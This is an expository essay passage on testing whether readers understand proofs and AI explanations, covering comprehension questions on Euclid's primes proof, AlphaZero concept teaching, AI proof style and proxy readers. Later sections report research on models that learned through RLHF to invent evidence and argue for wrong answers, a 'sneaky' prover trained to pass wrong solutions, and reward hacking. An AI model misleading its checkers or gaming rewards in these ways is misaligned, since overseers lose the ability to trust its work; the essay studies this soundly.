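5. Therefore q divides the difference between n and p₁p₂…pₖ, which is 1.
6. No prime divides 1, so the supposition in line 1 is false.

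A teacher could test each aspect with one question:

| Aspect | Question | Right answer | A wrong answer and what it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of terms | What does "q divides n" mean? | n/q is a whole number | "You can divide n by q." The reader allows fractions, so line 6 makes no sense to them. |
| Logical status | Is line 1 a known fact, a result of the proof or an assumption? | An assumption, which the proof refutes | "A known fact." The reader has not recognised a proof by contradiction. |
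| Justification | Why does q divide 1 in line 5? | It divides both n and the product, so it divides their difference | "Because 1 divides every number." The reader has reversed the relation. |
| Summary | What is the main idea? | Some prime must divide the product plus 1, but no prime on the list can | "Multiplying primes gives ever bigger numbers, so they never run out." The reader has noticed size and missed divisibility. |
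| Components | Which of lines 2, 3 and 4 still hold if the list leaves out some primes? | Lines 2 and 3 | "None of them." The reader has not seen that the construction works for any list. |
| Transfer | How should line 2 change to prove that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4? | n = 4p₁p₂…pₖ − 1 | "It can stay the same." The reader has kept the formula without asking what it has to do. |
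| Examples | Which new primes do lines 2 and 3 give for the list 2, 5, 11? | 3 and 37, since 2 × 5 × 11 + 1 = 111 = 3 × 37 | "111." The reader thinks that n is always prime. |

The transfer question is the hardest. The list now contains only the primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. The old formula no longer works, because a list containing only 3 would give n = 4, whose only prime factor is 2. The new formula ensures that n leaves remainder 3. Since n is odd, each of its prime factors leaves remainder 1 or 3. If they all left remainder 1, n would too, so at least one leaves remainder 3. That factor must be on the list, and the old argument then shows that it divides 1, which is impossible.

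The mistake in the last row is common, according to *Euclid's Proof of the Infinitude of Primes (c. 300 BC)*. Readers who test the idea on the first few primes may become more confident in it, because 2 + 1, 2 × 3 + 1 and the next three numbers made this way (31, 211 and 2,311) are all prime. The first exception is 30,031, which equals 59 × 509, according to notes from UC Riverside. A list that skips some primes, such as 2, 5 and 11, exposes the mistake sooner. That example comes from a teacher writing on the blog Computational Complexity (2015).

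Some wrong answers are ambiguous. A student who summarises the proof as "n would be a new prime" may be reasoning correctly about the imaginary complete list of primes. If no prime on that list divided n, then n itself would have to be prime, which is also a contradiction. That reasoning cannot explain a student's claim that 111 is prime, so asking for an example as well as a summary distinguishes the two cases.

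These seven aspects may not be enough, because the mathematicians in the interviews also mentioned recognising where a proof stops being routine and why the obvious approach fails, neither of which education researchers had discussed.

### How researchers validated the tests

Writing seven questions may take only an afternoon, but showing that they measure understanding takes much longer. Mejia-Ramos and his colleagues later developed multiple-choice tests for three proofs, including one about primes. According to the project's grant summary on Grantome, they started with open-ended questions, which a small sample of mathematics students answered in interviews. Davies reports that they then held further interviews with students and mathematicians, ran large trials, and cut each test from 20 questions to 12 because some were redundant.

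In the last trial, each test had a Cronbach's alpha above 0.7, the usual minimum. Alpha is high when people who do well on some questions also do well on the rest. This indicates that the questions measure something in common, but that could be reading speed or general ability. Researchers can help rule this out by asking students in interviews why they chose an answer.

Davies gave the primes test to 82 students on a second-year introduction to proof course in the United States. They averaged 6.6 out of 12, and alpha was slightly lower, at 0.66. Scores correlated moderately (0.44) with final marks in the course. In the University of Edinburgh's *Proof comprehension questions* (2021), a lecturer who used the seven aspects to write questions for a third-year analysis course reports that students averaged about 75% and found the questions quite hard.

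The seven aspects may not be seven separate abilities. In Davies's data, 11 of the 12 primes questions seemed to measure the same underlying ability. In another study, with fewer than 150 students, those who did well on one of the three tests usually did well on the others. So a teacher who only wants to rank students may need just a few questions. But to find out what a particular student has misunderstood, the teacher needs a question where the misunderstanding would affect the student's answer.

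The main drawback is that every proof needs its own test, which takes work to write. Bickerton and Sangwin (2020), in *Practical Online Assessment of Mathematical Proof*, reduce this work by breaking a proof down into a checklist. A teacher can use the checklist to generate questions that software marks automatically, but somebody still has to check that the questions work.

### Explaining the proof back

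An older method is to have the reader explain the proof to an examiner. Universities commonly examined mathematics aloud until the eighteenth century, when they switched to written papers, partly because of alleged corruption. An examiner can ask follow-up questions, so reciting is less likely to succeed. A student who has memorised the primes proof can say that q divides 1, but may have no reply when asked what would happen if line 2 added 2 instead.

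In an oral exam, a confident student may get too much credit, and a sympathetic examiner may supply a missing step without noticing. Examiners can reduce both problems by agreeing on some follow-up questions in advance and having a second person mark a recording. Neither the examiner nor the second marker should know which explanation the student read.

Measuring comprehension through written summaries takes less work. Davies asked the same 82 students to summarise the primes proof in 40 words or fewer, with the proof in front of them. Fourteen academics and doctoral students in mathematics or mathematics education then compared the summaries two at a time and picked the better one. They made 919 comparisons, typically taking 22 seconds each, and a statistical model turned their choices into scores.

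The judges agreed fairly well, but it is unclear what they were measuring. Their scores correlated only weakly (0.23) with the multiple-choice test, and no single piece of mathematical content in a summary predicted its score. The proof the students read ended by showing that q was both equal to 1 and greater than 1, but 22 students, more than a quarter, summarised an argument with a different contradiction, and the judges do not seem to have marked them down. Davies suggests that some of these students may have been remembering another version of the proof. If so, they could have written a good summary without learning anything from the text. An unfamiliar proof, or a short test before reading, would reduce this risk.

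Judges may also reward how an answer is written. In *Explorable Proofs*, Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues (2026) tested software that connects each step of a written proof to a Lean version, so readers can try it on numbers they choose. Sixteen computer science students studied some theorems with this software and others with an ordinary text and the Gemini chatbot. An instructor compared their descriptions without knowing which tool they had used, and preferred those written after using the software in 77.5% of comparisons for one proof and 90% for the other.

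The instructor defended one of these choices by saying that the preferred answer used precise notation and the other could be misread. The rejected answer was in words but described the right idea. Two graduate students who graded some of the descriptions agreed closely on how detailed they were (a kappa of 0.82) but less closely on how much understanding they showed (0.56), so graders evidently find detail easier to recognise than comprehension.

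### Predicting what an AI will do

When an AI system explains its own decisions, researchers can test whether people can predict those decisions. In forward simulation, as in the heatmap experiments, people predict the system's output in new cases. In counterfactual simulation, they see one case with its output and explanation, then either predict what the output would be if some detail changed or name a change that would reverse the decision.

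In the earlier example, a bank's model rejects an applicant because of their postcode, but its explanation cites their debts. A reader who trusts the explanation will predict that the model would accept the same applicant with smaller debts. Running the model on the changed application shows that the prediction is wrong. If nearly every reader makes the same wrong prediction, the explanation is probably unfaithful, but if only some do, they have probably misread it.

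People can often predict a model's output without understanding how the model produces it. If a model rejects 80% of loan applications, somebody who always predicts "rejected" will be right 80% of the time, so a test should contain roughly equal numbers of approvals and rejections. People can also predict what a sensible lender would do, and they will be right whenever the model does the same. A good test therefore includes cases in which the model's decision differs from a sensible lender's. It also compares people who saw explanations with people who did not.

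Baer and colleagues avoided the second problem by using artificial curves, where common sense did not help. Some of their participants predicted well but named the wrong rule, so anyone testing prediction should also ask people to state the rule.

### Finding planted errors

To test whether readers can spot a mistake, an examiner can change one step of a correct explanation and ask whether it still works, where it fails and how to repair it. For example, changing + 1 to + 2 in line 2 of the primes proof breaks it. Lines 3 and 4 still hold, and it now follows in line 5 that q divides 2. This is possible because q can be 2, so there is no contradiction. A reader who knows what the 1 is for should reject the altered proof, but one who only recognises the familiar pattern may accept it.

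Mejia-Ramos and colleagues recommend a similar question for proofs in which the author has to choose a suitable number. Students can sometimes identify the right choice by matching symbols. To prevent this, a teacher can give them a bad choice and ask why the proof would then fail.

Undergraduates are often poor at this kind of checking. Davies describes a study by Annie and John Selden in which eight mathematics students judged other students' arguments with limited success, apparently because they focused on surface features such as calculations. Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock tracked the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year students, and found that the students' eyes moved back and forth between lines less often. A reader who rarely looks back is unlikely to notice that a step does not follow from an earlier one.

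A comprehension test that asks readers to find errors planted in proofs must also include correct proofs and count false alarms, because a reader who calls every proof wrong will catch every planted error. The errors should be in the reasoning, since a reader can spot a misprint without following the argument. If readers know there is exactly one error, they can find it by elimination, so some proofs should have none and others more than one. Even then, finding an error in one line is no evidence that the reader understands the rest.

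### New problems and later tests

A transfer problem asks readers to solve something new with the idea they have just learned. The main difficulty is choosing how new the problem should be. Several of the mathematicians Weber interviewed set problems such as proving that √3 is irrational, after proving in lectures that √2 is. The usual proof supposes that √2 = a/b in lowest terms, so a² = 2b². Then 2 divides a², so it divides a, and a similar argument shows that it divides b, contradicting the assumption. A student can get full marks on the √3 problem by copying this proof and changing each 2 to a 3, except in the exponents.

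A better question is why the same method does not prove that √4 is irrational. Replacing every 2 in the √2 proof with a 4 seems to prove this, although √4 is 2. The mistake is assuming that if 4 divides a², then 4 divides a. When a is 2, 4 divides a² but not a. Students who have only learned to swap symbols will struggle to find this mistake.

Kambhamettu and colleagues exposed a specific gap in understanding with a transfer question, which asked how a theorem could be generalised. The theorem is that multiplying four consecutive whole numbers and adding 1 always gives a square, as in 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 + 1 = 25. The proof multiplies the outer pair and the inner pair separately. The two products always differ by 2, so they can be written as m − 1 and m + 1, and (m − 1)(m + 1) + 1 = m². A participant who had used the chatbot wrote that the theorem works whenever the pairs differ by a constant and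 "there's a + 1 in the end". But for 1, 3, 5 and 7, adding 1 to the product gives 106, which is not a square. The outer product is 7 and the inner one is 15, which are 4 below and 4 above 11, so the number to add is 4², giving 105 + 16 = 121 = 11². A participant who had used the software wrote, correctly, that the added constant has to change with the spacing.

Failing a transfer problem is weaker evidence than passing one, because a reader may understand every part of an explanation and still not think of the step that the new problem needs. Davies cites a study in which even high-achieving mathematics students, who were good readers in general, had significant difficulty applying new material to a closely related problem. A very able reader may also solve the problem without using the explanation, which is another reason to test people who have not seen it.

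Researchers can also repeat any of these tests days or weeks later, with new questions and without notes or AI, as some of the trials with learners did. They should ask whether participants have studied the subject since the first test, and record who doesn't return. If the people who have forgotten most stay away, the average score will overstate how much the group remembers.

### Three levels of evaluation

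Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed a widely used classification of ways to evaluate explanations, which Baer and colleagues summarise. It has three levels, according to who takes part and how realistic the task is:

| Level | Who takes part | What they do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | experts in the field | a real task | referees look for gaps in a newly submitted proof |
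| Human-grounded | people who need not be experts | a simplified task | participants predict how an AI will classify artificial curves |
| Functionally grounded | nobody | nothing, because a program calculates a score | a program deletes the pixels that a heatmap highlights and measures the effect |

Any of the tests described so far can belong to either of the first two levels. An evaluation is application-grounded if loan officers predict a model's decisions on applications they are handling, and human-grounded if online volunteers predict its decisions about invented applicants. Application-grounded evaluations are more convincing, but experts are expensive and real tasks are hard to control.

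Functionally grounded scores and tests in which an AI model stands in for the reader cannot measure comprehension directly, because no human reader takes part. At best, they predict what people will understand, and researchers have to test people to find out whether those predictions are right. They are appealing because user studies take far more time and money.

### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

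Kim also worked on a test of transfer using AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract ideas from the system that people do not have and teach them to four of the world's best players.

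AlphaZero combines a neural network, which turns each position into thousands of numbers called activations, with a search through possible continuations. The researchers selected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. For each position, they compared the continuation that the search preferred with clearly worse ones. They assumed that AlphaZero preferred it because of some concept, which they represented as a list of weights, v, on the activations:

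```
minimise ‖v‖₁
subject to  v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t)  at every step t
```

Here z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the activations after t steps of the preferred and the worse continuation. The constraint requires the weighted sum to be at least as high along the preferred continuation as along the worse one. The inequality is reversed when the plan is to avoid something. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, favours concepts that involve few activations. The trivial solution, in which every weight is 0, has to be excluded.

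This procedure produced many candidates, including familiar ideas and patterns specific to one position. The researchers filtered them in two ways:

1. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. A concept counted as teachable if this helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
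2. They checked whether a concept was easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from grandmasters' games, which suggests that it was new to people. This removed 27.1% of the remainder.

About 17 of every 1,000 candidate concepts would pass both filters. Each concept that passed was a list of numbers with no description in words, so the researchers taught it through chess puzzles that illustrated it.

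In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move from Black, then retreated to that square. This seemingly pointless detour matters because the pawn move weakens the defences around Black's king. White can later give up the queen for two less valuable pieces and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose.

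Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first or last stage at random and never told the players which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

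| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, because eight rises and two falls with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3 across 13 concepts. The average gain would probably still be significant, but only narrowly. If rises and falls were equally likely, eight or more of the ten changes would be rises about one time in 18.

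The more serious problem is that the study had no control group. The players might have improved because they practised on similar puzzles, because the later puzzles were easier, or because they learned to look for surprising moves in general. The researchers acknowledge the last possibility, but reply that top players already look for such moves routinely. When they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they controlled for general improvement by training it on random positions for comparison. They could have done the same with people by showing some grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles before the final test.

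Matching AlphaZero's move is also an imperfect sign of understanding. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), describes scoring errors in both directions. In the final stage, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move but played another, which counted as a failure. In the first stage, one player chose the right move but missed an important part of the plan behind it, and this counted as a success. The players' written comments contain evidence of understanding that the scores leave out.

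The study suggests that experts can learn something from a superhuman system using only a few well-chosen examples, though the researchers call it just a proof of concept. They also propose letting players try their own moves and see how AlphaZero replies, to learn why their plans fail.

### Designing a sound evaluation

Suppose a university wants to know whether an AI-written explanation of a new theorem helps graduate students understand it. Staff could recruit students who have all passed the same course in number theory and divide them at random into three groups. The first group reads only the theorem and a note that Lean has accepted its proof. The second group also reads the AI's explanation, while the third reads the theorem, the note and a human expert's explanation. Everyone has the same amount of time and no access to AI, and then takes the same test.

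The group without an explanation shows how well students do with what they already know. If it scores 50% and the AI group scores 60%, the AI's explanation added about 10 points. The group given a human-written explanation shows whether a better result was possible. If that group scores 75%, the AI's explanation helped, but much less than a good one could. If it also scores 60%, the theorem may be hard, or the test may not be sensitive enough to separate good explanations from mediocre ones.

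Staff should report the readers' expertise alongside the results, because an explanation that suits graduate students may be useless to undergraduates and tedious for a specialist. The time limit matters because readers can make up for a bad explanation by spending longer on it. Kambhamettu and colleagues allowed 15 minutes for each pair of theorems, which was reasonable for short proofs but would be far too little for a research paper. If there is no limit, staff should at least record how long readers take.

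Banning AI during the test ensures the scores reflect the students' own work. Whether to allow it during the reading depends on the research question. Kambhamettu and colleagues gave their comparison group a chatbot because many students now read proofs with one, so their results show how the software compares with a chatbot but not with the text alone.

The test should cover more than one ability and score each separately. Kambhamettu and colleagues found that students answered most of the comprehension questions better after using the software than after using the chatbot, averaging 2.59 out of 3 against 1.67. The software made no significant difference when students had to put the scrambled steps of a proof in order. They placed 59% of the steps correctly after using it and 64% after using the chatbot. Using only one of these measures would have missed either the benefit or its limit.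 For the new theorem, a reasonable minimum would be a justification question, a planted error and a transfer problem, with another transfer problem a few weeks later.

The groups also have to be large enough. By a common rule of thumb, each needs about 16/d² people to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of d standard deviations. Self-explanation training raised scores by about 0.4 standard deviations in ordinary lectures, and detecting an effect of that size takes 16/0.16, or about 100 people per group. Few universities have 300 suitable graduate students, and a new research result may have only a dozen qualified readers in the world. In such cases, it is better to interview a few readers at length and report what each could do than to compare averages. Either way, whoever marks the answers should not know which explanation a reader had, and the researchers should publish their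 analysis plan in advance, as Baer and colleagues did.

### Why satisfaction and reading ease are weak substitutes

Asking readers whether an explanation was clear is much easier than testing their comprehension. Their answers can help predict whether people will use the explanation, but they are poor evidence that people understood it. Students liked e-Proofs, the slides with recorded commentary, but Kambhamettu and colleagues note that these brought no measured improvement in comprehension. The heatmap experiment with curves also suggests that ratings are least informative when an explanation is wrong, which is when an overseer most needs a warning.

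Reading-ease formulas do not involve a reader at all. The best known, Rudolf Flesch's, uses only the average length of sentences and words:

```
206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)
```

A score near 100 means the text is very easy to read. The sentence "No prime divides one" has four words and five syllables, so it scores 206.835 − 4.06 − 105.75, or about 97. "Each prime divides one" has the same counts and so the same score, although it is false and would invalidate the proof. Shuffling the six lines of the primes proof would not change their score either.

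Long sentences and rare words can make a text harder to follow, so a very low readability score may be a reason to revise it. But simpler wording can hide problems, as it did when Zhu and colleagues had a model rewrite arithmetic justifications.

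## What happens when AI explanations are optimised to be understood?

Developers can train an AI system to write explanations that earn a high score, so the explanations depend on what the score measures. A reading-ease formula, for example, would reward short words even in a false proof. Developers can instead reward text that a weaker model can check, or text that people approve of, but neither is quite the same as rewarding text that people understand. AI systems also write in distinctive ways, which researchers have begun to document by comparing AI proofs with human ones.

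### How AI proofs read now

In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three AI models re-prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*. For each proposition, the model received the statement and a list of what it could cite: Euclid's definitions, his basic assumptions (the postulates and common notions) and the earlier propositions. It did not see Euclid's proof. Claude Opus 4.6 proved the full set three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did so once each. The researchers then compared each proof's citations with those in Thomas Heath's English translation.

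They measured similarity by dividing the number of items both proofs cite by the number that at least one cites. If one proof cites four items, another cites three, and they share two, the similarity is 2/5, or 0.4. Two Opus proofs of the same proposition averaged about 0.68, while an Opus proof and Heath's averaged about 0.37.

| | Heath | Opus 4.6 | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
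| Average words per proof | 314 | 568 | 702 | 375 |
| Citations in all 465 proofs | 1,889 | about 3,575 | over 4,900 | over 4,900 |
| Share of citations to definitions and basic assumptions | 13% | about 40% | 40% | 48% |
| Proofs that take a different route from Heath's | – | 27% | 7% | 35% |

Li and colleagues call the AI style "building from the ground up". Where Heath's text cites a late, powerful proposition, a model tends to work from definitions and earlier results. Proposition 18 of Book V is an extreme case, in which the two proofs had no citations in common. It states that if a is to b as c is to d, then a + b is to b as c + d is to d. Since 2 : 3 = 4 : 6, for example, 5 : 3 = 10 : 6. Euclid argues by contradiction from three earlier propositions. The AI proof went back to Euclid's definition of equal ratios:

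```
a : b = c : d  means that, for all positive whole numbers m and n,
               ma > nb exactly when mc > nd,
               ma = nb exactly when mc = nd,
               ma < nb exactly when mc < nd
```

A proof from this definition compares m(a + b) with nb. If n is no larger than m, then m(a + b) is greater than nb, because mb is already at least as large as nb. For the same reason, m(c + d) is greater than nd. If n is larger than m, subtracting mb from both sides leaves ma to compare with (n − m)b. For the other ratio, subtracting md leaves mc to compare with (n − m)d. By the definition, these two comparisons always have the same result, so the new ratios are equal.

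That argument is short, and a reader who knows the definition needs little else to follow it. It also avoids a weakness in Euclid's proof, which assumes without justification that a magnitude in a certain ratio exists. So building from the ground up does not always make a proof harder to understand. Li and colleagues expect it often does, because readers have more citations to follow and must look further back, but they did not test this with readers.

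Part of the difference in citations may come from the design of the experiment. The models had to list everything they used, whereas Heath could leave an obvious assumption unstated, and about 68% of the Opus proofs followed Heath's route at a different level of detail. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the models still cited earlier propositions than Heath did when the researchers counted only citations of propositions. Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer later propositions made almost no difference.

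Research mathematics is a harder test of exposition than Euclid, because readers do not already know the argument. First Proof, a non-profit organisation, collects problems that mathematicians have solved but not published and gives them to AI systems. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports how four systems performed on ten such problems. In June 2026, 30 experts refereed the 39 solutions much as they would for a journal, without knowing which system had written each one. For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

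Those grades reveal little about exposition, because the editors told referees to give any correct and comprehensible solution at least "minor revisions", however badly written it was. In their comments, the referees repeatedly complained that AI systems worked through routine steps in meticulous detail and hurried over the hardest ones, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" that they did not give. One correct solution was so pedantic that referees struggled to follow its train of thought. Another included an outline of its strategy that a referee called misleading at best. None of the solutions to a problem about Möbius bands had a diagram, although mathematicians in that field need diagrams to check a construction. But the referees thought one solution by ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was perhaps slightly clearer than a typical human one.

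Poor citation also limited readers' understanding. In one problem, coins have weights adding up to 1, and each lands heads with probability p. The task is to find the values of p for which the total weight of the heads is at least p with probability at least p. A system called ProofCouncil proved that this holds for some values, such as 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, using a condition about colourings. The referees recognised the condition as a case of a conjecture almost 40 years old. ProofCouncil had not made this connection, so it missed a published result that settles the problem for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and its readers did not learn that the problem belonged to a known area.

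In October 2026, referees scored exposition separately on ten new problems. First Proof (2026) reports that a newer version of ProofCouncil, which combines several models, solved nine of them, but about a third of its solutions received negative average scores for exposition. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that only four received full marks. These results show that the strongest system could solve research problems more reliably than it could explain the solutions. They can't be used to measure how much the writing had improved since June, because both the problems and the scoring had changed.

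### Training a model to write for a weaker checker

A model that earns its reward only for correct answers has no reason to make its working easy to follow. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI added a reader to the training. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, paired a large model, the prover, with a much smaller one, the verifier. The names come from interactive proofs such as the protocol with locked boxes. The training on school arithmetic problems went roughly as follows:

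1. The verifier studies solutions labelled right or wrong and learns to estimate whether a new solution is right.
2. The prover writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for a correct solution that the verifier finds convincing. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for a wrong solution that the verifier finds convincing.
3. The verifier trains again, now with the new solutions, and the cycle repeats.

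Without the sneaky role, the helpful prover could score well by using whatever style the verifier favoured, and the verifier would never learn that a wrong solution can have the same style.

The researchers then asked people with limited time to check the solutions. As training progressed, people became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's work and less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. By contrast, when the researchers trained a model only to get answers right, people made nearly twice as many errors judging its heavily optimised solutions as its less optimised ones. However, training the helpful prover to be legible limited its own accuracy, which rose only about half as much as that of a model trained purely for correct answers.

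This is good evidence, for simple arithmetic, that writing for a weak model can also help people. But the prover was rewarded for being easy to check, which is not the same as being easy to understand. In the earlier example of factorising 8,051, a reader can easily check the answer "83 × 97" by multiplying, but would learn more about how to factorise the next number from the observation that 8,051 is 90² − 7². A prover in this game gets no extra reward for including that observation, because the verifier already accepts the answer.

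Much later work on oversight has also concentrated on checking. In AI debate, one system makes a case, another challenges it, and a weaker judge decides between them. Recent versions reduce the work of checking by requiring the judge to inspect only a small part of a very long computation, but a person can check one disputed step without understanding the rest of the argument.

A developer might avoid the loss of accuracy by having one model solve the problem and another explain the finished solution. *ProofTeller*, by Jobanputra, Kovtunova and colleagues, tested the explanation step by giving nine language models verified proofs about cell biology, recipes and drone flights. The models had to pick out the key steps, summarise the reasoning, and write a short message for a particular reader, such as a drone pilot.

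People who did the same task chose key steps from throughout the proof. On a scale from 0 for the conclusion to 1 for the deepest premises, their choices averaged about 0.4, while most models stayed close to the conclusion. Five raters also judged the human-written messages more appropriate for their readers, with an average score of 4.59, compared with 3.89 for the best of the four models they rated. These models were fairly small or old, so current ones may do better.

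In a follow-up, the researchers gave two models either the full proof or only the facts it started from. For drone warnings, experts preferred the messages based on full proofs in 82.5% of cases. "At risk of crash due to proximity to a static rock ahead" is more useful to a pilot than a message with the rock's coordinates. For biology, however, they more often preferred the messages written without the proof. In one case, the proof had replaced "glioblastoma" with a more general term. The model with the full proof wrote of "cancer models", while the one without it named the disease. A model given a complete, correct proof can therefore write a worse explanation than one given only the starting facts.

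### Testing explanations on an AI student

The small verifier in the OpenAI experiment is a simple example of a proxy reader, an AI model used in place of a human to test whether an explanation can be understood. It only judges whether a solution is right. An AI student comes closer to testing comprehension:

1. The student answers questions on a topic without an explanation.
2. A fresh copy of the student reads the explanation and answers the same questions.
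3. The explanation's score is the difference between the two results.

This amounts to measuring usable information, with the AI student as the reader. It is much cheaper than recruiting several hundred graduate students. Because each copy of the AI student starts afresh, the test can also compare ten versions of one explanation without earlier versions affecting later results, which is impossible with a single human reader. A developer could use the score as a reward and train a model on millions of such tests.

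The method fails when the student model has already learned the material. If it answers 95% of the questions correctly unaided, even a perfect explanation can add only five percentage points. A bad explanation can also score well by prompting the model to recall what it learned in training. Suppose a proof of the unit distance result just said "apply Golod–Shafarevich". A model trained on the theorem might fill in the rest, while a human reader unfamiliar with it would have to look it up. Researchers can reduce this problem by using results newer than the model or invented facts.

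AI students may also read differently from people. A language model can refer back to any part of a text that fits in its context window, whereas a person has to remember an earlier line or go and find it. GPT-6 Astra's proofs of Euclid cite 8.5 items on average, which could be a nuisance for a person but not for another model. A capable student may also fill in a missing step without any sign of difficulty, so an explanation could score well despite having the fault that First Proof's referees complained about. A weaker student might notice the gap, but it might also fail on steps that people find easy.

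Researchers therefore need to compare proxy scores with human ones, but there is little evidence so far. In the AlphaZero study, the grandmasters worked only on chess concepts that an AI student had already learned, not on the rejected ones, so the study cannot show whether the AI student's results predicted theirs. Zhu and colleagues compared AI readers with undergraduates, but only on judging whether answers were right.

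The *ProofTeller* results give reason to be cautious about automatic scores in general. Jobanputra and colleagues first scored the models' texts by how closely they resembled human-written ones. Llama 3.1 8B was among the best on these scores, while GPT-4.1 mini generally ranked lower. But when people rated messages from four models for appropriateness, GPT-4.1 mini came first and Llama 3.1 8B came last. This is indirect evidence about AI students, because the automatic scores did not involve a reader and the ratings did not test comprehension.

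Even if a proxy's scores match people's results well, they may stop matching once a developer trains a model against the proxy. Training rewards any text that raises the student's score, including text that helps only the student. Goodhart's law applies to proxy readers as much as to counts of solved problems. A developer should therefore test people again after the training, using explanations written by the trained model.

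### When people approve of wrong answers

Human approval might seem a safer target, because a real person reads the explanation. Developers commonly train models to earn that approval through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and the first model learns to write answers that the second scores highly.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affected people's ability to judge a model's answers. Participants had between three and ten minutes to decide whether an answer was right, where the answer was either a response to a question about a long passage or a computer program. After RLHF, the model convinced people more often but was no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people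 accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and by 18 for the programs.

The model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to argue consistently for wrong answers, although the researchers had not asked it to deceive anyone. It also wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried. A person who mistakes a wrong answer for a right one gives it the same approval, so the training rewards both. The sneaky prover learned something similar because its developers had set it that task, whereas this model's behaviour was a side effect of ordinary training. Zhu and colleagues recently saw the same pattern when preference training made one model's wrong answers harder to catch. Participants with more time might have caught more errors, but overseers often have deadlines too.

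AI explanations can shape what readers believe even when every statement in them is true. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that AI systems can lead a judge to the correct verdict and still choose which true claims to present and how to frame them. For example, a drug that cuts the risk of a disease from two in 10,000 to one in 10,000 can be described as halving the risk or as sparing one person in 10,000. Both descriptions are true and support the verdict that the drug works, but they will leave most readers with different ideas of how much it matters. The paper uses a mathematical model of debate, not an experiment on people. Still, it follows that an evaluator should ask what readers now believe, as well as whether they reached the right verdict.

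### What polish removes

An explanation can also be honest, correct and pleasant to read, yet hard to learn from. Tao argues that human proofs contain "natural friction" where the author struggled. An author might apologise for a clumsy step, prove one lemma with unusual care or change the notation halfway through. Readers learn from these signs where to slow down. AI systems can remove the signs along with the typos, so that routine and difficult steps look equally easy. As an example of friction, Tao describes a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that he covered in frustrated notes when he was young. He came to understand how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers, and eventually he sought them out.

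The argument is plausible, and it fits the finding that students who heard a lecturer's commentary on a proof later remembered less than those who studied the proof alone. But Tao was an exceptionally able and determined reader, and many others presumably gave up on Bourgain's writing. Hard-to-read writing is useful only if it slows readers at the difficult steps, and much bad writing is hard to read throughout. An author can help more readers by saying which step is hard and why earlier attempts failed. Tao recommends that authors describe their failed attempts, and notes that current AI tools reveal little about theirs.

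Training a model to put the friction back could lead to the familiar problem of reward hacking. If readers gave higher marks to proofs with a few apologetic remarks, a model could learn to add them whether or not the steps were hard, and readers could no longer use them to identify the hard steps.

### Letting readers test a proof themselves

The Lean-based software of Kambhamettu and colleagues lets readers experiment with a proof rather than rewriting it for them. They call the result an explorable proof. One of their examples is the theorem that x² − 1 is never prime when x is a whole number greater than 2. This holds because x² − 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1), and both factors are then greater than 1. A reader can move a slider to x = 5 and see each step worked out with that number, ending in 24 = 4 × 6. At x = 2 the result is 3, which is prime, and the software marks the steps that no longer hold.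 The reader can see that the theorem needs x > 2 because the first factor is now 1.

To make this possible, an AI model writes a Lean version of the proof that follows the written one step by step. Another model links the two versions, and software runs the Lean version on whatever number the reader chooses. The values in each worked example therefore come from Lean, not a chatbot's arithmetic. Readers can also click a statement to see which earlier steps it depends on and which later steps use it.

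Students answered most comprehension questions better with this software than with a chatbot, perhaps because they explored much more. In recordings of 12 students, each looked at an average of 10.8 numerical examples, about a third of which broke the theorem's assumptions. With the chatbot, students asked an average of only 2.8 questions. Many of those questions were requests for worked examples, but typing a question and reading the reply takes longer than moving a slider.

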